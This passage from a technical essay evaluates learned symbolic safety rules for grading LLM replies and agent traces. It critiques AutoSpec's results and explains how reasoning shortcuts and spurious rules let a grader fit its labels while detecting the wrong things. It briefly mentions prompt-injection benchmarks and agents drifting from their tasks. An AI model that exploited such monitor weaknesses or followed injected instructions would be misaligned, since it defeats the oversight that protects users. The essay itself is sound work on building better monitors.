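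Names can also be wrong from the start. Some ILP systems invent predicates and give them placeholder names such as `inv1`, which a person or an LLM must then replace. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) hid the real names in small logic programs about family relations and arithmetic, and asked seven LLMs to restore them. GPT-4o and o3-mini restored nearly all of them. But for a predicate that meant "is a divisor of", GPT-4o and two other models suggested a name meaning the reverse, "is divisible by". Four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Command R+) then failed to choose the right name, although it was among the suggestions.

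The 14 human judges gave the right name the highest average score, but individually they were less reliable. For a predicate that meant "parent", four rated `ancestor` as fully correct and another four as partly correct. Gentili and colleagues also tried 24 predicates from a real chemistry dataset, and could not tell without a chemist whether the suggested names were meaningful. Current models would probably do better on the arithmetic, but a safety grader most needs names that its readers can trust when the vocabulary is specialized.

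A predicate's name can fail to describe what the predicate detects, even if people chose the name carefully. This happens in reasoning shortcuts, where a system reaches correct verdicts using wrongly learned concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The designers supply this rule and train a neural network to recognise the two concepts, but the training data label each image only with the correct action. A network that reports `red_light` whenever it detects a pedestrian still gets every action right.

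*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) formally defines this problem, called a reasoning shortcut, as a learned distribution p(C | X) over concepts C given input X that achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training set but does not match the true concept distribution. More examples of the same kind don't help, because every label already fits. Accuracy on held-out actions doesn't reveal the mistake either. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone changes the rule. Suppose the designers now let the car proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. The network has recorded the pedestrian as a red light, so the car drives on.

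An LLM that answers a plainly worded question has not learned its concepts from the grader's verdicts, so it should be less prone to this. But the problem can return if a tester adjusts the questions, or fine-tunes the model that answers them, until the final verdicts match the experts' labels. Suppose one rule flags replies that give a wrong dose, and another flags replies that tell the patient to stop a prescribed drug. After such adjustment, the second rule's predicate, `advises_stopping`, might also come out true for replies that give a wrong dose. The verdicts would still be right, but some explanations would be false. If a clinician then added an exception to the second rule for cases in which the patient's doctor had agreed to stop the drug, the grader could also pass wrong doses in those cases.

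### Checking predicates one at a time

Someone who audits only the rule can confirm that the verdict follows from the recorded facts, but not that those facts are true of the reply, that each predicate measures what its name suggests, or that the vocabulary omits nothing important. The auditor can also read any predicates written as code. If an LLM supplies the answers, the auditor can read the question but has to judge the model by its answers.

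The direct remedy is to label the predicates as well as the verdicts. People answer one question, such as "Does this reply ask about the patient's history?", for a sample of replies, without seeing the model's answers or the verdicts. The tester then compares their answers with the model's. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that labelling m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m, which is why few datasets include such labels. A tester who already has a rule needs to check only the predicates in it. The rule above uses three, even if the learner chose them from 20. Non-clinicians can also answer many of the questions.

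If the LLM is right on 59 randomly chosen replies in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that its accuracy on that predicate is above 95%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Checking three predicates this way takes 177 narrow judgements. But accuracy on a random sample is a poor measure when the property is rare. If only one reply in ten includes a question about the patient's history, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. The tester should therefore include enough replies with the property and report accuracy on them separately.

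The sample should also include cases with only one of two properties that usually occur together or lead to the same verdict. For example, a picture of a pedestrian with no traffic light would reveal the car's mistake, and a response that gives a wrong dose but doesn't advise stopping a drug would reveal the grader's mistake. The tester should repeat these checks whenever the model that answers the questions changes, because a new version may interpret the same question differently while the rule looks the same.

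Checking predicates one at a time will not reveal that one is missing, because nobody labels a property that is not on the list. To find a missing predicate, the tester has to look for replies where the expert and the grader disagree even though every recorded fact is correct, and ask the expert what else mattered.

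## How well do learned rules grade the actions of AI agents?

An agent's actions are easier to turn into predicates than medical advice is. A program can check whether the command a coding agent is about to run deletes a file, without using a language model. This may be why the closest test of learned safety rules so far, by Ma and colleagues, concerns agents. They tested AutoSpec, their system for revising expert-written safety rules with ILP. Its main scores were 0.98 out of 1 for coding agents and 0.93 for household robots. On traces that AutoSpec clearly had not learned from, it scored 0.96 and 0.84, and a flaw in the code data makes even the 0.96 hard to interpret.

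### Traces, events and predicates

Each event in an AutoSpec trace records the agent's action, the tool's output, the time, the state of the environment, and whether the event comes before an action, after one, or at a change of state.

AutoSpec's predicates are small programs that each check one event. For code, `destructive_os_inst` is true if the action runs a destructive command such as `rm -rf`. For robots, `near_danger_zone` is true if the robot approaches a hazard such as a stove or a knife. The library has 16 to 24 predicates per domain. Ma and colleagues built it on the library from *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a language for writing safety rules for agents.

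Each label applies to a whole trace because a supervisor often knows that a session went wrong without knowing which step caused it. Rules fire on single events, so AutoSpec classifies a trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events.

This makes false alarms more likely on long traces. A rule set with an independent 2% chance of wrongly firing on each harmless event would flag about 10% of safe traces with five events and 98% of those with 200. The code traces in AutoSpec's tests average 1.4 events and the robot traces 5.1, so its false-alarm rates may not hold for agents that work for hundreds of steps.

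### The refinement loop

AutoSpec revises its rules in rounds, each with four steps:

1. It runs the current rules on all the labelled traces and collects the counterexamples. A missed unsafe trace means that the rules are too narrow, and a false alarm means that they are too broad.
2. It gives these to ILASP, with the missed unsafe traces as positive examples and the false alarms as negative ones. ILASP looks for the shortest combination of predicates that covers every positive example and no negative one.
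3. It turns the predicates in ILASP's answer into candidate edits.
4. It scores each candidate on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one, provided that this improves on the current rules. If nothing does, it stops.

There are four kinds of edit.

| Edit | What it does | Traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | Adds a predicate to a rule's condition | Fewer |
| AddException | Adds a negated predicate to a rule's condition | Fewer |
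| AddDisjunct | Adds another rule to the set | More |
| Relax | Deletes a literal from a rule's condition | More |

A candidate can combine several edits, because a change that catches a missed trace often causes a false alarm elsewhere. When Ma and colleagues allowed only one edit at a time on the code data, the final score fell from 0.98 to 0.72.

AutoSpec uses ILASP only to suggest predicates, not to write the whole rule set. ILASP is given only the traces that the current rules get wrong, so its suggestions could cause errors on traces that the rules already grade correctly. AutoSpec therefore checks each candidate against all the labels. The loop can never lower the score on the labelled traces, but there is no such guarantee for new ones.

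Ma and colleagues don't compare AutoSpec with a plain search over short rules or with an established rule learner such as RIPPER, so their results don't show whether the task needs ILP. They justify using ILP by arguing that there are too many combinations of predicates and edits to try. That is true of whole rule sets, but 24 predicates allow only 1,152 conditions with one or two literals, and a computer could test them all on 191 short traces very quickly. For comparison, AutoSpec tested 319 candidates for code and 600 for robots.

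### A network rule in two rounds

The paper's running example has 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces. The starting rule flags every network call (`E` stands for an event):

`unsafe(E) :- net_call(E).`

In the first round, AutoSpec finds that this rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that run a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. ILASP identifies `is_pkg_mgr` as the predicate that sets them apart, and AutoSpec adds it as an exception:

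`unsafe(E) :- net_call(E), not is_pkg_mgr(E).`

Precision, the share of flagged traces that are unsafe, rises to 0.75. The rule catches nine of the ten unsafe traces, so at this precision it still flags three safe ones.

In the second round, AutoSpec looks at the unsafe trace that the rule misses. This script steals credentials and reaches the network through a separate process, so `net_call` is never true. ILASP finds that the script reads credentials (`rd_cred`) and contacts an external host (`ext_host`), and AutoSpec adds another rule:

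`unsafe(E) :- rd_cred(E), ext_host(E).`

The rule set now catches all ten unsafe traces, and the loop ends.

Both edits look sensible, but the labels give them little support. The exception passes every network call made by a package manager, including one that installs malicious software. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of dangerous code, covers this risk with a scenario in which the agent installs an unofficial version of a popular library. In the example, the exception lets no unsafe trace through because none of the ten depends on such a call. The rule about credentials is based on a single trace.

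As written, the credentials rule would miss a script that reads credentials in one step and sends them away in the next, although Ma and colleagues use this combination to explain why agents need better rules. A rule fires only if all its literals hold on the same event, but according to the paper, this rule's two predicates hold at different steps of the trace. A predicate can look back at earlier events, so someone could write one that covers this case, but AutoSpec can't invent it.

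### The data and the scores

The code data consist of 191 traces. The 91 unsafe ones come from RedCode and cover 25 kinds of risk, with up to four traces of each. GPT-5.1-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, generated the 100 safe ones.

The robot data consist of 100 traces in which GPT-5.1-Codex controls a simulated household robot. The tasks come from SafeAgentBench, which has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Annotators labelled 52 traces unsafe and 48 safe.

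Ma and colleagues report three measures. Write TP for the number of unsafe traces that a grader flags, FP for the number of safe traces that it flags, and FN for the number of unsafe traces that it misses. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

On the code traces, for example, the expert rules caught 37 unsafe traces, missed one and wrongly flagged 31 safe ones. Their recall is 37/38 = 0.974, but their precision is 37/68 = 0.544, which gives an F1 of 0.698. AutoSpec chooses its edits mainly by F1, which gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight.

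The paper compares AutoSpec with four other graders. The first is the set of expert rules that AutoSpec starts from. The second is an LLM classifier with five safe and five unsafe traces in its prompt, though the paper does not name the model. The third is AutoSpec with ILP replaced by a simple ranking of predicates by coverage, and the fourth tries random edits.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
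|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | | | | | |
| Expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 31 | 1 |
| LLM classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0 | 12 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 |
| Random edits | 0.536 | 0.974 | 0.692 | 32 | 1 |
| AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2 | 0 |
| **Robots** | | | | | |
| Expert rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| LLM classifier | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 | 9 | 4 |
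| AutoSpec without ILP | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 | 26 |
| Random edits | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

AutoSpec has the highest F1 in both domains. For comparison, a grader that flagged all 100 robot traces would have an F1 of 0.684, which is better than the expert rules and slightly better than AutoSpec without ILP.

The expert rules fail in opposite ways on code and on robots. They miss almost nothing on code, as expected, since Wang and colleagues wrote those rules for RedCode, one kind of risk at a time. On robots, they miss two thirds of the unsafe traces, even though Wang and colleagues had reported that the robot completed none of the hazardous tasks they tested from SafeAgentBench when their rules were on.

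Different definitions of "unsafe" may explain much of this. Wang and colleagues counted hazardous tasks that the robot completed, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The annotators for AutoSpec also labelled a trace unsafe if the robot approached a danger zone without precautions, handled a fragile object with too much force, carried liquid near electronics or ignored the risk of a collision. Rules designed to prevent the final damage would miss many of these traces. AutoSpec may therefore have improved on the experts' rules partly by learning a definition that the experts had not been given.

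The predicates, which include `near_danger_zone`, `handling_fragile_object` and `carrying_liquid`, also closely match the annotators' criteria, so the learner started with much of the definition behind the labels.

### What the test without ILP shows

Removing ILP lowered F1 from 0.980 to 0.480 on code and from 0.933 to 0.667 on robots. In a separate run on code, which started from a single rule that caught nothing, AutoSpec reached an F1 of 0.980 with ILP and 0.203 without it. The abstract's claim that ILP gives up to 4.8 times the F1 comes from this run.

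Ma and colleagues found that ILP's suggestions were much better than those of the ranking by coverage. They conclude that ILP is essential, but other methods of choosing predicates might also have beaten that ranking.

The 0.480 is also strange, because the expert rules scored 0.698 before any edits. Ma and colleagues say that, without ILP, the loop overfit the traces it learned from. But overfitting can't explain the drop, because they report the same precision (1.0) and recall (0.316) on the learning traces as on the test traces. And since the loop accepts only improvements, it could have ended at 0.480 on the learning traces only if the expert rules had scored even lower there.

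### Were the test traces new?

According to the paper, AutoSpec learned from one part of the data, and the main table reports results on a held-out part. The numbers for robots don't fit this description.

AutoSpec missed 3 unsafe robot traces and had a recall of 0.942, so it must have caught 49 of 52. The caught and missed traces also add up to 52 for the LLM classifier (48 caught, 4 missed), the expert rules (17 caught, 35 missed), and AutoSpec without ILP (26 caught, 26 missed). The whole dataset contains only 52 unsafe traces, so if all of them were in the test set, none were left to learn from.

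The F1 scores suggest the same thing. Ma and colleagues report F1 on the learning traces for each round. For robots, it rose from 0.493 to 0.933, and the main table gives exactly these values as the "held-out" scores of the expert rules and AutoSpec, respectively. AutoSpec's robot scores were therefore most likely measured on traces it had learned from. The table is not simply a copy of the learning results, though, because the version without ILP has different scores in the two places (0.758 and 0.667).

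The code rows have a smaller inconsistency. The misses and recall of the other four graders all imply 38 unsafe traces in the test set. AutoSpec missed none and raised two false alarms, so with 38 unsafe traces its precision would be 38/40 = 0.950. The reported precision of 0.960 would require 48 unsafe traces. Either AutoSpec's row comes from a different set of traces or one of the numbers is wrong. With 38 unsafe traces, its F1 would be 0.974 instead of 0.980.

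A separate experiment gives more reliable evidence. Ma and colleagues used a random 70% of each dataset to learn the rules and kept the other 30% to represent new tasks.

| Domain | F1 on learning traces | F1 on new traces | Precision on new traces | Recall on new traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.973 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Robots | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

These test sets are small, with about 57 code traces and 30 robot traces. The paper does not give the counts behind its percentages, but only a few combinations of counts match them. For code, the most likely combination is that the rules caught 22 of 24 unsafe traces and raised no false alarms. With only 24 unsafe traces, the 95% confidence interval for recall would be 73% to 99%.

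For robots, the rules most likely caught 16 of 18 unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 4 of 12 safe ones. A robot that stopped a third of harmless household tasks would be very annoying to use. A grader that flagged all 30 traces would have an F1 of 0.75, not far below AutoSpec's 0.842. Ma and colleagues report no other graders on this split, so we can't tell how much the learned rules improve on the expert ones.

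The code traces used to test the rules were probably similar to those used to learn them. Guo and colleagues wrote one dangerous program by hand for each of the 25 kinds of risk, then had GPT-4 and Mistral-Large produce variants by renaming variables, restructuring the code or using different libraries. A random split puts variants of the same program in both the learning and test sets. If a kind of risk has four traces, there is about a 97% chance that a test trace has at least one other variant of its program in the learning set. The 0.957 therefore measures how well the rules recognise new versions of familiar dangers. A tester would have to keep whole kinds of risk out of the learning set to find out whether the rules recognise unfamiliar ones.

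### Where the safe code came from

The most serious problem with the code data is that the safe and unsafe traces come from different sources. The unsafe ones come from RedCode. Ma and colleagues produced the safe ones by prompting GPT-5.1-Codex to write harmless programs that resemble the unsafe categories but "avoid triggering security predicates".

If these are the predicates in AutoSpec's library, the safe programs are safe partly because they were written to avoid matching them. The rules are built from these predicates, so they will rarely fire on those programs. Real harmless programs often do suspicious-looking things, such as deleting old logs, reading a password from a configuration file or sending data to a company's own server. Precision on GPT-5.1-Codex's programs is therefore weak evidence of how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

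The expert rules still raised 31 false alarms, so the instruction did not work perfectly, and some of the safe programs must resemble the dangerous ones closely enough to be useful as tests. But AutoSpec could have removed these false alarms either by learning what makes the programs harmless or by learning what distinguishes GPT-5.1-Codex's programs from RedCode's.

The second possibility could arise through `write_to_io`, one of the predicates in the library. In AgentSpec's rules, it covers a program that prints what it has downloaded. RedCode checks whether some attacks succeeded by looking for particular text in the program's output, so those programs have to print something. If the safe programs print less often, `write_to_io` would help separate them from the unsafe ones even where printing is harmless. The paper includes worked examples but not the final rule sets, so readers can't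 check whether AutoSpec used the predicate this way.

This kind of shortcut can matter a lot in related classifiers. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. Of its 18 datasets, six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random benign one. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when they came from datasets left out of training. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

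The effect on AutoSpec could be smaller because its code rules have at most 24 predicates, while Fomin's classifiers had thousands of features. Each class comes from a single source, so the effect can't be measured by holding out a source, as Fomin did. For example, holding out RedCode would remove all the unsafe traces.

Some of the "unsafe" labels are also questionable. Wang and colleagues inspected the RedCode programs that their rules had flagged and judged every flagged program in four of the 25 categories to be harmless. These included all 24 programs in the "unsafe deserialization" category, which only unpacked predefined data and printed it. AutoSpec has up to four traces per category, so as many as 16 of its 91 unsafe traces could come from these four categories. A rule set that caught every trace with such a label would also stop harmless programs.

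The robot data have less of this problem because the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex, controlled the robot in both the safe and unsafe traces. This may be one reason the robot scores are lower.

### What a cleaner test would need

A cleaner test would use safe and unsafe traces from the same agents working on similar tasks, with labels that depend on what the agents did. Several recent datasets come close to this.

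*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes traces collected with AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. A program labels a trace unsafe if the agent carries out those instructions. If the agent reads and ignores them, the trace is safe but still contains the attacker's text, so a rule can't tell safe traces from unsafe ones just by detecting that text.

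*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses 108 pairs of traces generated by Claude Opus 4.6. Each pair has one harmless trace and one in which the agent drifts from its task, with the same instruction, environment and opening steps. The harmless and drifting groups each total 531 steps, so average length cannot distinguish them.

*ATBench* (2026) also pairs safe and unsafe traces, and people audited all of them. *HINTBench* (2026) creates risky traces by altering safe ones at one to three points, and three annotators independently reviewed 1,147 candidates. A learner might detect signs of the editing instead of the danger. Checking the rules on some unaltered traces would help exclude that possibility.

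Nobody seems to have run AutoSpec on data like these. The nearest result for learned rules on traces from a single source is in *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They ran a coding agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, on 300 programming tasks, and learned rules from 180 of the runs to predict which others would fail. Like AutoSpec, their system combines predicates into several alternative rules, but it finds the rules by local search instead of ILP. It stops a run once the rules have fired often enough.

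On the other 120 runs, the rules stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. About 91% of the stopped runs were failures, but so were 82% of all 120 runs. This is much weaker than AutoSpec's performance, but the two aren't directly comparable. The target here was task failure, which is probably harder to recognise than a dangerous command, and the team had chosen settings that miss many failures to keep wrong stops rare. The result still shows that learned rules can perform modestly when the source of a trace no longer reveals its label.

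*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026), a later system for safety rules, also scored lower than AutoSpec's main results. It uses an LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to propose changes to a set of symbolic rules, and a program rejects any change that would make two rules contradict each other. The rules were tested on successive batches of traces, with labels revealed only after the rules had been applied. By the last batch, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe events was 0.81 on one safety benchmark and 0.76 on ATBench. These scores cover only the events on which a rule fired, about 80% and 88% of events respectively.

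These figures are closer to AutoSpec's 0.842 on new robot traces than to its 0.98 on code. The benchmarks and the measure are different, and the rules come from an LLM instead of ILP, so the comparison can't show which way of finding rules is better. But it suggests that scores near 0.98 are unusual when the test cases are new and varied.

### Hundreds of labels, not a handful

AutoSpec used 291 labels overall. In the 70/30 experiment, it used about 134 for code and 70 for robots. It also started from expert rules and a library of predicates that other researchers had written. Ma and colleagues did not test how performance changes with the number of labels, so their results don't show whether 20 labels would be enough.

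For a single rule of up to three literals and 24 predicates, the sample-size bound from earlier requires 128 labels to guarantee an error rate of at most 10% at 95% confidence. The code experiment had slightly more labels than this, and the robot experiment had far fewer. But AutoSpec learns several rules together, which requires more labels, and the bound assumes that the rules fit all the learning traces, which AutoSpec's rules did not.

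The LLM classifier used only ten labelled traces and had an F1 of 0.881 on robots. AutoSpec had an F1 of 0.842 on new robot traces, but the two scores come from different sets of traces. A fair comparison would give both methods the same labels and test them on the same new cases.

The labels also may not be the kind of expert labels that medicine or biosecurity needs. Ma and colleagues want AutoSpec to learn from the approvals and rejections that users give while an agent works. In the experiments, people labelled the traces by hand, but the paper doesn't report how often the labellers agreed.

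The total number of labels can also hide how little evidence there is for each rule. In the network example there were 25 labelled traces, but the rule about credentials came from one. Nguyen and colleagues deal with this by keeping a new rule inactive until enough labelled cases support it. They treat the rule's error rate q as unknown and update a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion:

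q ~ Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s)

Here s is the number of labelled cases that the rule covers and gets right, c is the number it covers and gets wrong, and α₀ and β₀ express the initial assumption about q. The rule becomes active only when a high quantile of this distribution is below a chosen limit. If every error rate is equally likely at first (α₀ = β₀ = 1) and the tester wants 95% confidence that the rule is wrong on at most 10% of the cases it covers, the rule needs 28 supporting cases and no contradictions. With only one supporting case, the tester could be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 78%.

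## Why can refinement leave a spurious rule in place, and what finds it?

Keeping a rule inactive until 28 labelled cases support it, as in the VEPA example, protects against rules learned from a single trace but not against spurious rules. If a chatbot's dangerous replies are all short, a rule that flags short replies gains supporting cases at least as fast as a rule about doses, and there may never be a counterexample. Refinement can also leave the spurious rule in place, because it changes a rule only in response to a counterexample.

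### A loop with nothing to correct

Write D for the set of labelled cases and H(x) for the verdict that the current rule set H gives on case x. The counterexamples are the cases whose label y differs from that verdict:

C(H) = {(x, y) ∈ D : H(x) ≠ y}

A refinement loop uses the counterexamples in C(H) to decide what to change, and it returns H when C(H) is empty. Ma and colleagues' AutoSpec algorithm includes this step. It can also stop while counterexamples remain if the score reaches a target, which was an F1 of 0.95 in their experiments.

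Let H* be the rule that the experts would endorse, and let Δ be the set of possible outputs on which H and H* give different verdicts. If the labels are correct, a labelled case can be a counterexample to H only if it lies in Δ. Refinement therefore leaves a wrong rule in place whenever no labelled case lies in Δ, however large Δ is.

In the medication example, three yes-or-no predicates allow eight descriptions of a reply. The rule `short_reply` and the intended rule, `gives_dose, not checks_history`, give different verdicts on four of them. Three describe short replies that the intended rule passes, and the fourth describes a long reply that gives a dose without checking the patient's history. The eight labelled replies cover only three of the eight descriptions, and the two rules agree on all three. So `short_reply` matches all eight labels, C(H) is empty, and the loop stops.

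Suppose the clinician now labels as unsafe a long reply that gives a dose without checking history. Five conditions fitted the first eight labels. `short_reply` and the three longer conditions that contain it miss the new reply, so only the intended condition remains, and ILASP or Popper would now return it. Another short dangerous reply, like replies 1 to 4, would not have eliminated any of the five.

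An MDL learner needs a second label of this kind before it drops `short_reply`, as with the short safe replies earlier. A loop that edits its current rules instead of relearning them could keep `short_reply` and add the intended rule as a second rule. The two rules together would fit all nine labels, but they would flag every short safe reply. After that, only a short reply labelled safe would count against `short_reply`.

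Ma and colleagues describe AutoSpec's loop as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a method for generating programs. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) lists a 2008 work by Armando Solar-Lezama among the early examples of CEGIS. In the standard version, a verifier checks each candidate program against a specification on all inputs, so a program without counterexamples is correct. AutoSpec has no specification of safety, and its "verification" step checks candidates against the labelled traces instead. Law and colleagues draw a similar distinction for ILASP2i, which resembles learners that can ask an oracle for counterexamples, but searches only the training examples and doesn't assume that anyone knows the correct definition.

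Ma and colleagues also suggest that the counterexamples left after refinement show where the library needs a new predicate. This helps when no available predicate can correct an error. But a spurious rule that fits perfectly leaves no counterexamples to reveal the missing predicate, and it would also pass ADVENT's check for missing predicates.

A held-out set from the same source has the same defect. If a share q of the source's outputs lies in Δ, then n random held-out cases all miss Δ with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 2% and n = 50, this happens 36% of the time. If the chatbot never writes long dangerous replies or short safe ones, q is zero and the rule scores 100% on any number of held-out cases. The score is accurate for that chatbot, but it doesn't show which features produced it. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) gives an example of two image classifiers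 that both did well on a task about glasses but relied on different features, including quite distinct spurious ones.

### How a wrong rule comes to fit

Several different problems can leave the labels outside Δ, and they need different remedies.

The simplest is a chance fit, which a dozen more balanced labels from the same source almost eliminated in the earlier calculation.

More labels do not fix confounded sampling, where the collection method ties a feature to the label, as in AutoSpec's code traces. Each additional case repeats the link and makes the tester more confident in the wrong rule.

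A condition can also be too rare to appear in the labels. Suppose one reply in 100 asks about the patient's history and then ignores the answer, for example by recommending ibuprofen to someone who has just mentioned a stomach ulcer. The intended rule passes such replies, and a random sample of 100 labels has a 37% chance of containing none of them. An MDL learner would need four of these replies before it added a rule with three literals, and collecting four would take about 400 random labels. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, note that leaving out such a condition lowers accuracy only slightly on a fixed set of cases, and that the set gives no signal to restore it.

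Refinement can also add spurious conditions. Suppose a sound rule flags four dangerous replies and one harmless one, and the loop searches for an exception that removes the false alarm. Any literal that holds for the harmless reply and for none of the dangerous ones qualifies. With n irrelevant predicates, each true of half the replies, and u dangerous replies, the expected number of qualifying literals is n/2ᵘ. For 20 predicates and four dangerous replies, this is 1.25. For example, the harmless reply might be the only one that contains a web link. Adding `not has_link` to the rule would then remove the false alarm, but the rule would miss every future dangerous reply that contains a link. With ten dangerous replies, the expected number of accidental exceptions falls to 0.02, so an exception is more trustworthy when it has been checked against more dangerous replies.

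*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) shows that refinement can go badly wrong even as every count of errors improves. The paper studies operational rules for a simulated self-driving car, which describe when the car should meet a safety requirement, here staying in its lane. The starting rule gave the wrong verdict on 27 of 198 simulated runs. For each wrong verdict, a search found the smallest change to the inputs that made the simulator's outcome match the rule. An LLM received the original and changed inputs and revised the rule, using only the operators and variables of a fixed grammar.

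The mismatches fell from 27 to 0 with all eight LLM variants. The team then used expert ratings to measure the share of predicates in each revised rule that had a basis in the stated operating conditions and the data. This "semantic validity" ranged from 0.2 to 1.0.

| LLM | Mismatches left | Semantic validity | Clarity of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
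| GPT-5 Instant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek DeepThinking | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In these five cases, the worst rule came with the best explanation. GPT-5 Instant and Qwen3 Max also followed the grammar perfectly, so correct form did not guarantee that a rule made sense. A typical fault was adding a bound, such as by changing "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8" when nothing in the operating conditions supported the 8. Gaaloul and colleagues warn that such changes can look like extra caution.

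The paper's worked example has a stranger fault that the paper doesn't mention. The original rule passes a moving car that is less than 5.0 units behind the vehicle ahead. A run at 4.2 units fails and the same run at 4.0 units passes, so the LLM lowers the limit to 4.1. The new rule fits both runs but implies that a car is safer when it drives closer to the vehicle ahead.

This was a small study of one driving subsystem. The team counted mismatches on the same 198 runs that had guided the revisions, so zero mismatches shows only that the LLMs could fit those runs.

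### Asking experts about disputed cases

Learners that query users are almost as old as ILP. *Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) describes two approaches from the 1990s. Luc De Raedt's learner had users judge whether a rule was correct, which works only if they notice when a rule is wrong. Francesco Bergadano's had users invent counterexamples from scratch.

A less demanding approach is active learning, in which the learner picks unlabelled cases for the expert to label. The rules that fit the labels so far are together called the version space, and a useful case is one on which they disagree. As *On the Discrimination Power and Effective Utilization of Active Learning Measures in Version Space Search* (2017) puts it, "it makes no sense to query something all known hypotheses agree about".

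Five conditions fit the eight medication replies, and they disagree about four kinds of reply.

| Unlabelled reply | Conditions that flag it | Label under the intended rule | Conditions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no dose, no history check | 2 of 5 | safe | 3 |
| Short, gives a dose, checks history | 2 of 5 | safe | 3 |
| Short, no dose, checks history | 1 of 5 | safe | 4 |
| Long, gives a dose, no history check | 1 of 5 | unsafe | 1 |

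Labeling the long dangerous reply would identify the intended rule at once, but the learner can't know this in advance. If the clinician called that reply safe, the label would rule out only one condition. A learner that prefers the most even split therefore starts with one of the first two rows and reaches the intended rule after two or three labels. Labeling random replies from the original chatbot might never identify it.

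Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALITrees*, tested this approach on small decision trees, which are close relatives of rule sets because each path through a tree is a list of conditions. Their method, REAL, gives each tree h a loss L(h), equal to its error rate on the labels plus a penalty for each leaf. It then lists every tree that is nearly as good as the best tree h*:

L(h) ≤ (1 + ε) · L(h*)

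The trees in this set vote on each unlabelled case, and trees with a lower loss get more weight. REAL selects the case with the most divided vote for labelling. Because the set includes trees that make a few errors, the method also works when some labels are wrong.

The team started with 20 labels on each of 20 public datasets. To reach 70% of the total possible gain in accuracy, REAL often needed less than half as many labels as random selection. Other active learning methods were less dependable and sometimes needed more than twice as many labels as random selection. REAL's advantage grew with moderate label noise but disappeared when the team flipped 45% of the labels in an artificial task.

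These results may not carry over to spurious rules. The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so the results show that REAL reaches a given accuracy sooner, not that it removes spurious features. REAL also did worse than random selection when the labels came from a weighted sum of 20 features, which small trees can't represent well. Similarly, if a safety grader's vocabulary lacks an important predicate, none of its candidate rules is right, so their disagreements may direct the expert to the wrong cases.

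Choosing which cases to label can reduce the number of labels needed most when disputed cases are rare. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) estimates how many times more labels random selection needs than a well-chosen sequence. The ratio is roughly the total number of cases divided by the number of disputed ones, so if 2% of cases are disputed, random selection needs about 50 times as many labels. The paper gives no guarantee for the worst case.

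ILP systems can use active learning too. *Active Inductive Logic Programming for Code Search* (2018) presents ALICE, a tool that learns a search pattern from code examples its users label. The 2023 paper on image labelling criticizes ALICE for not ranking the examples by how informative they are. The 2026 work on program induction does rank examples this way, and it derives a limit on the number of questions, based on prior assumptions about which programs are likely.

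The closest evidence from real experts comes from He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*. They wanted LLMs to classify what tutors were doing in mathematics lessons, using a written codebook with 30 possible labels. Six LLMs, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied an early version of the codebook to 6,595 remarks. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark by

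D(u) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of the n models that chose label c. D(u) is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label.

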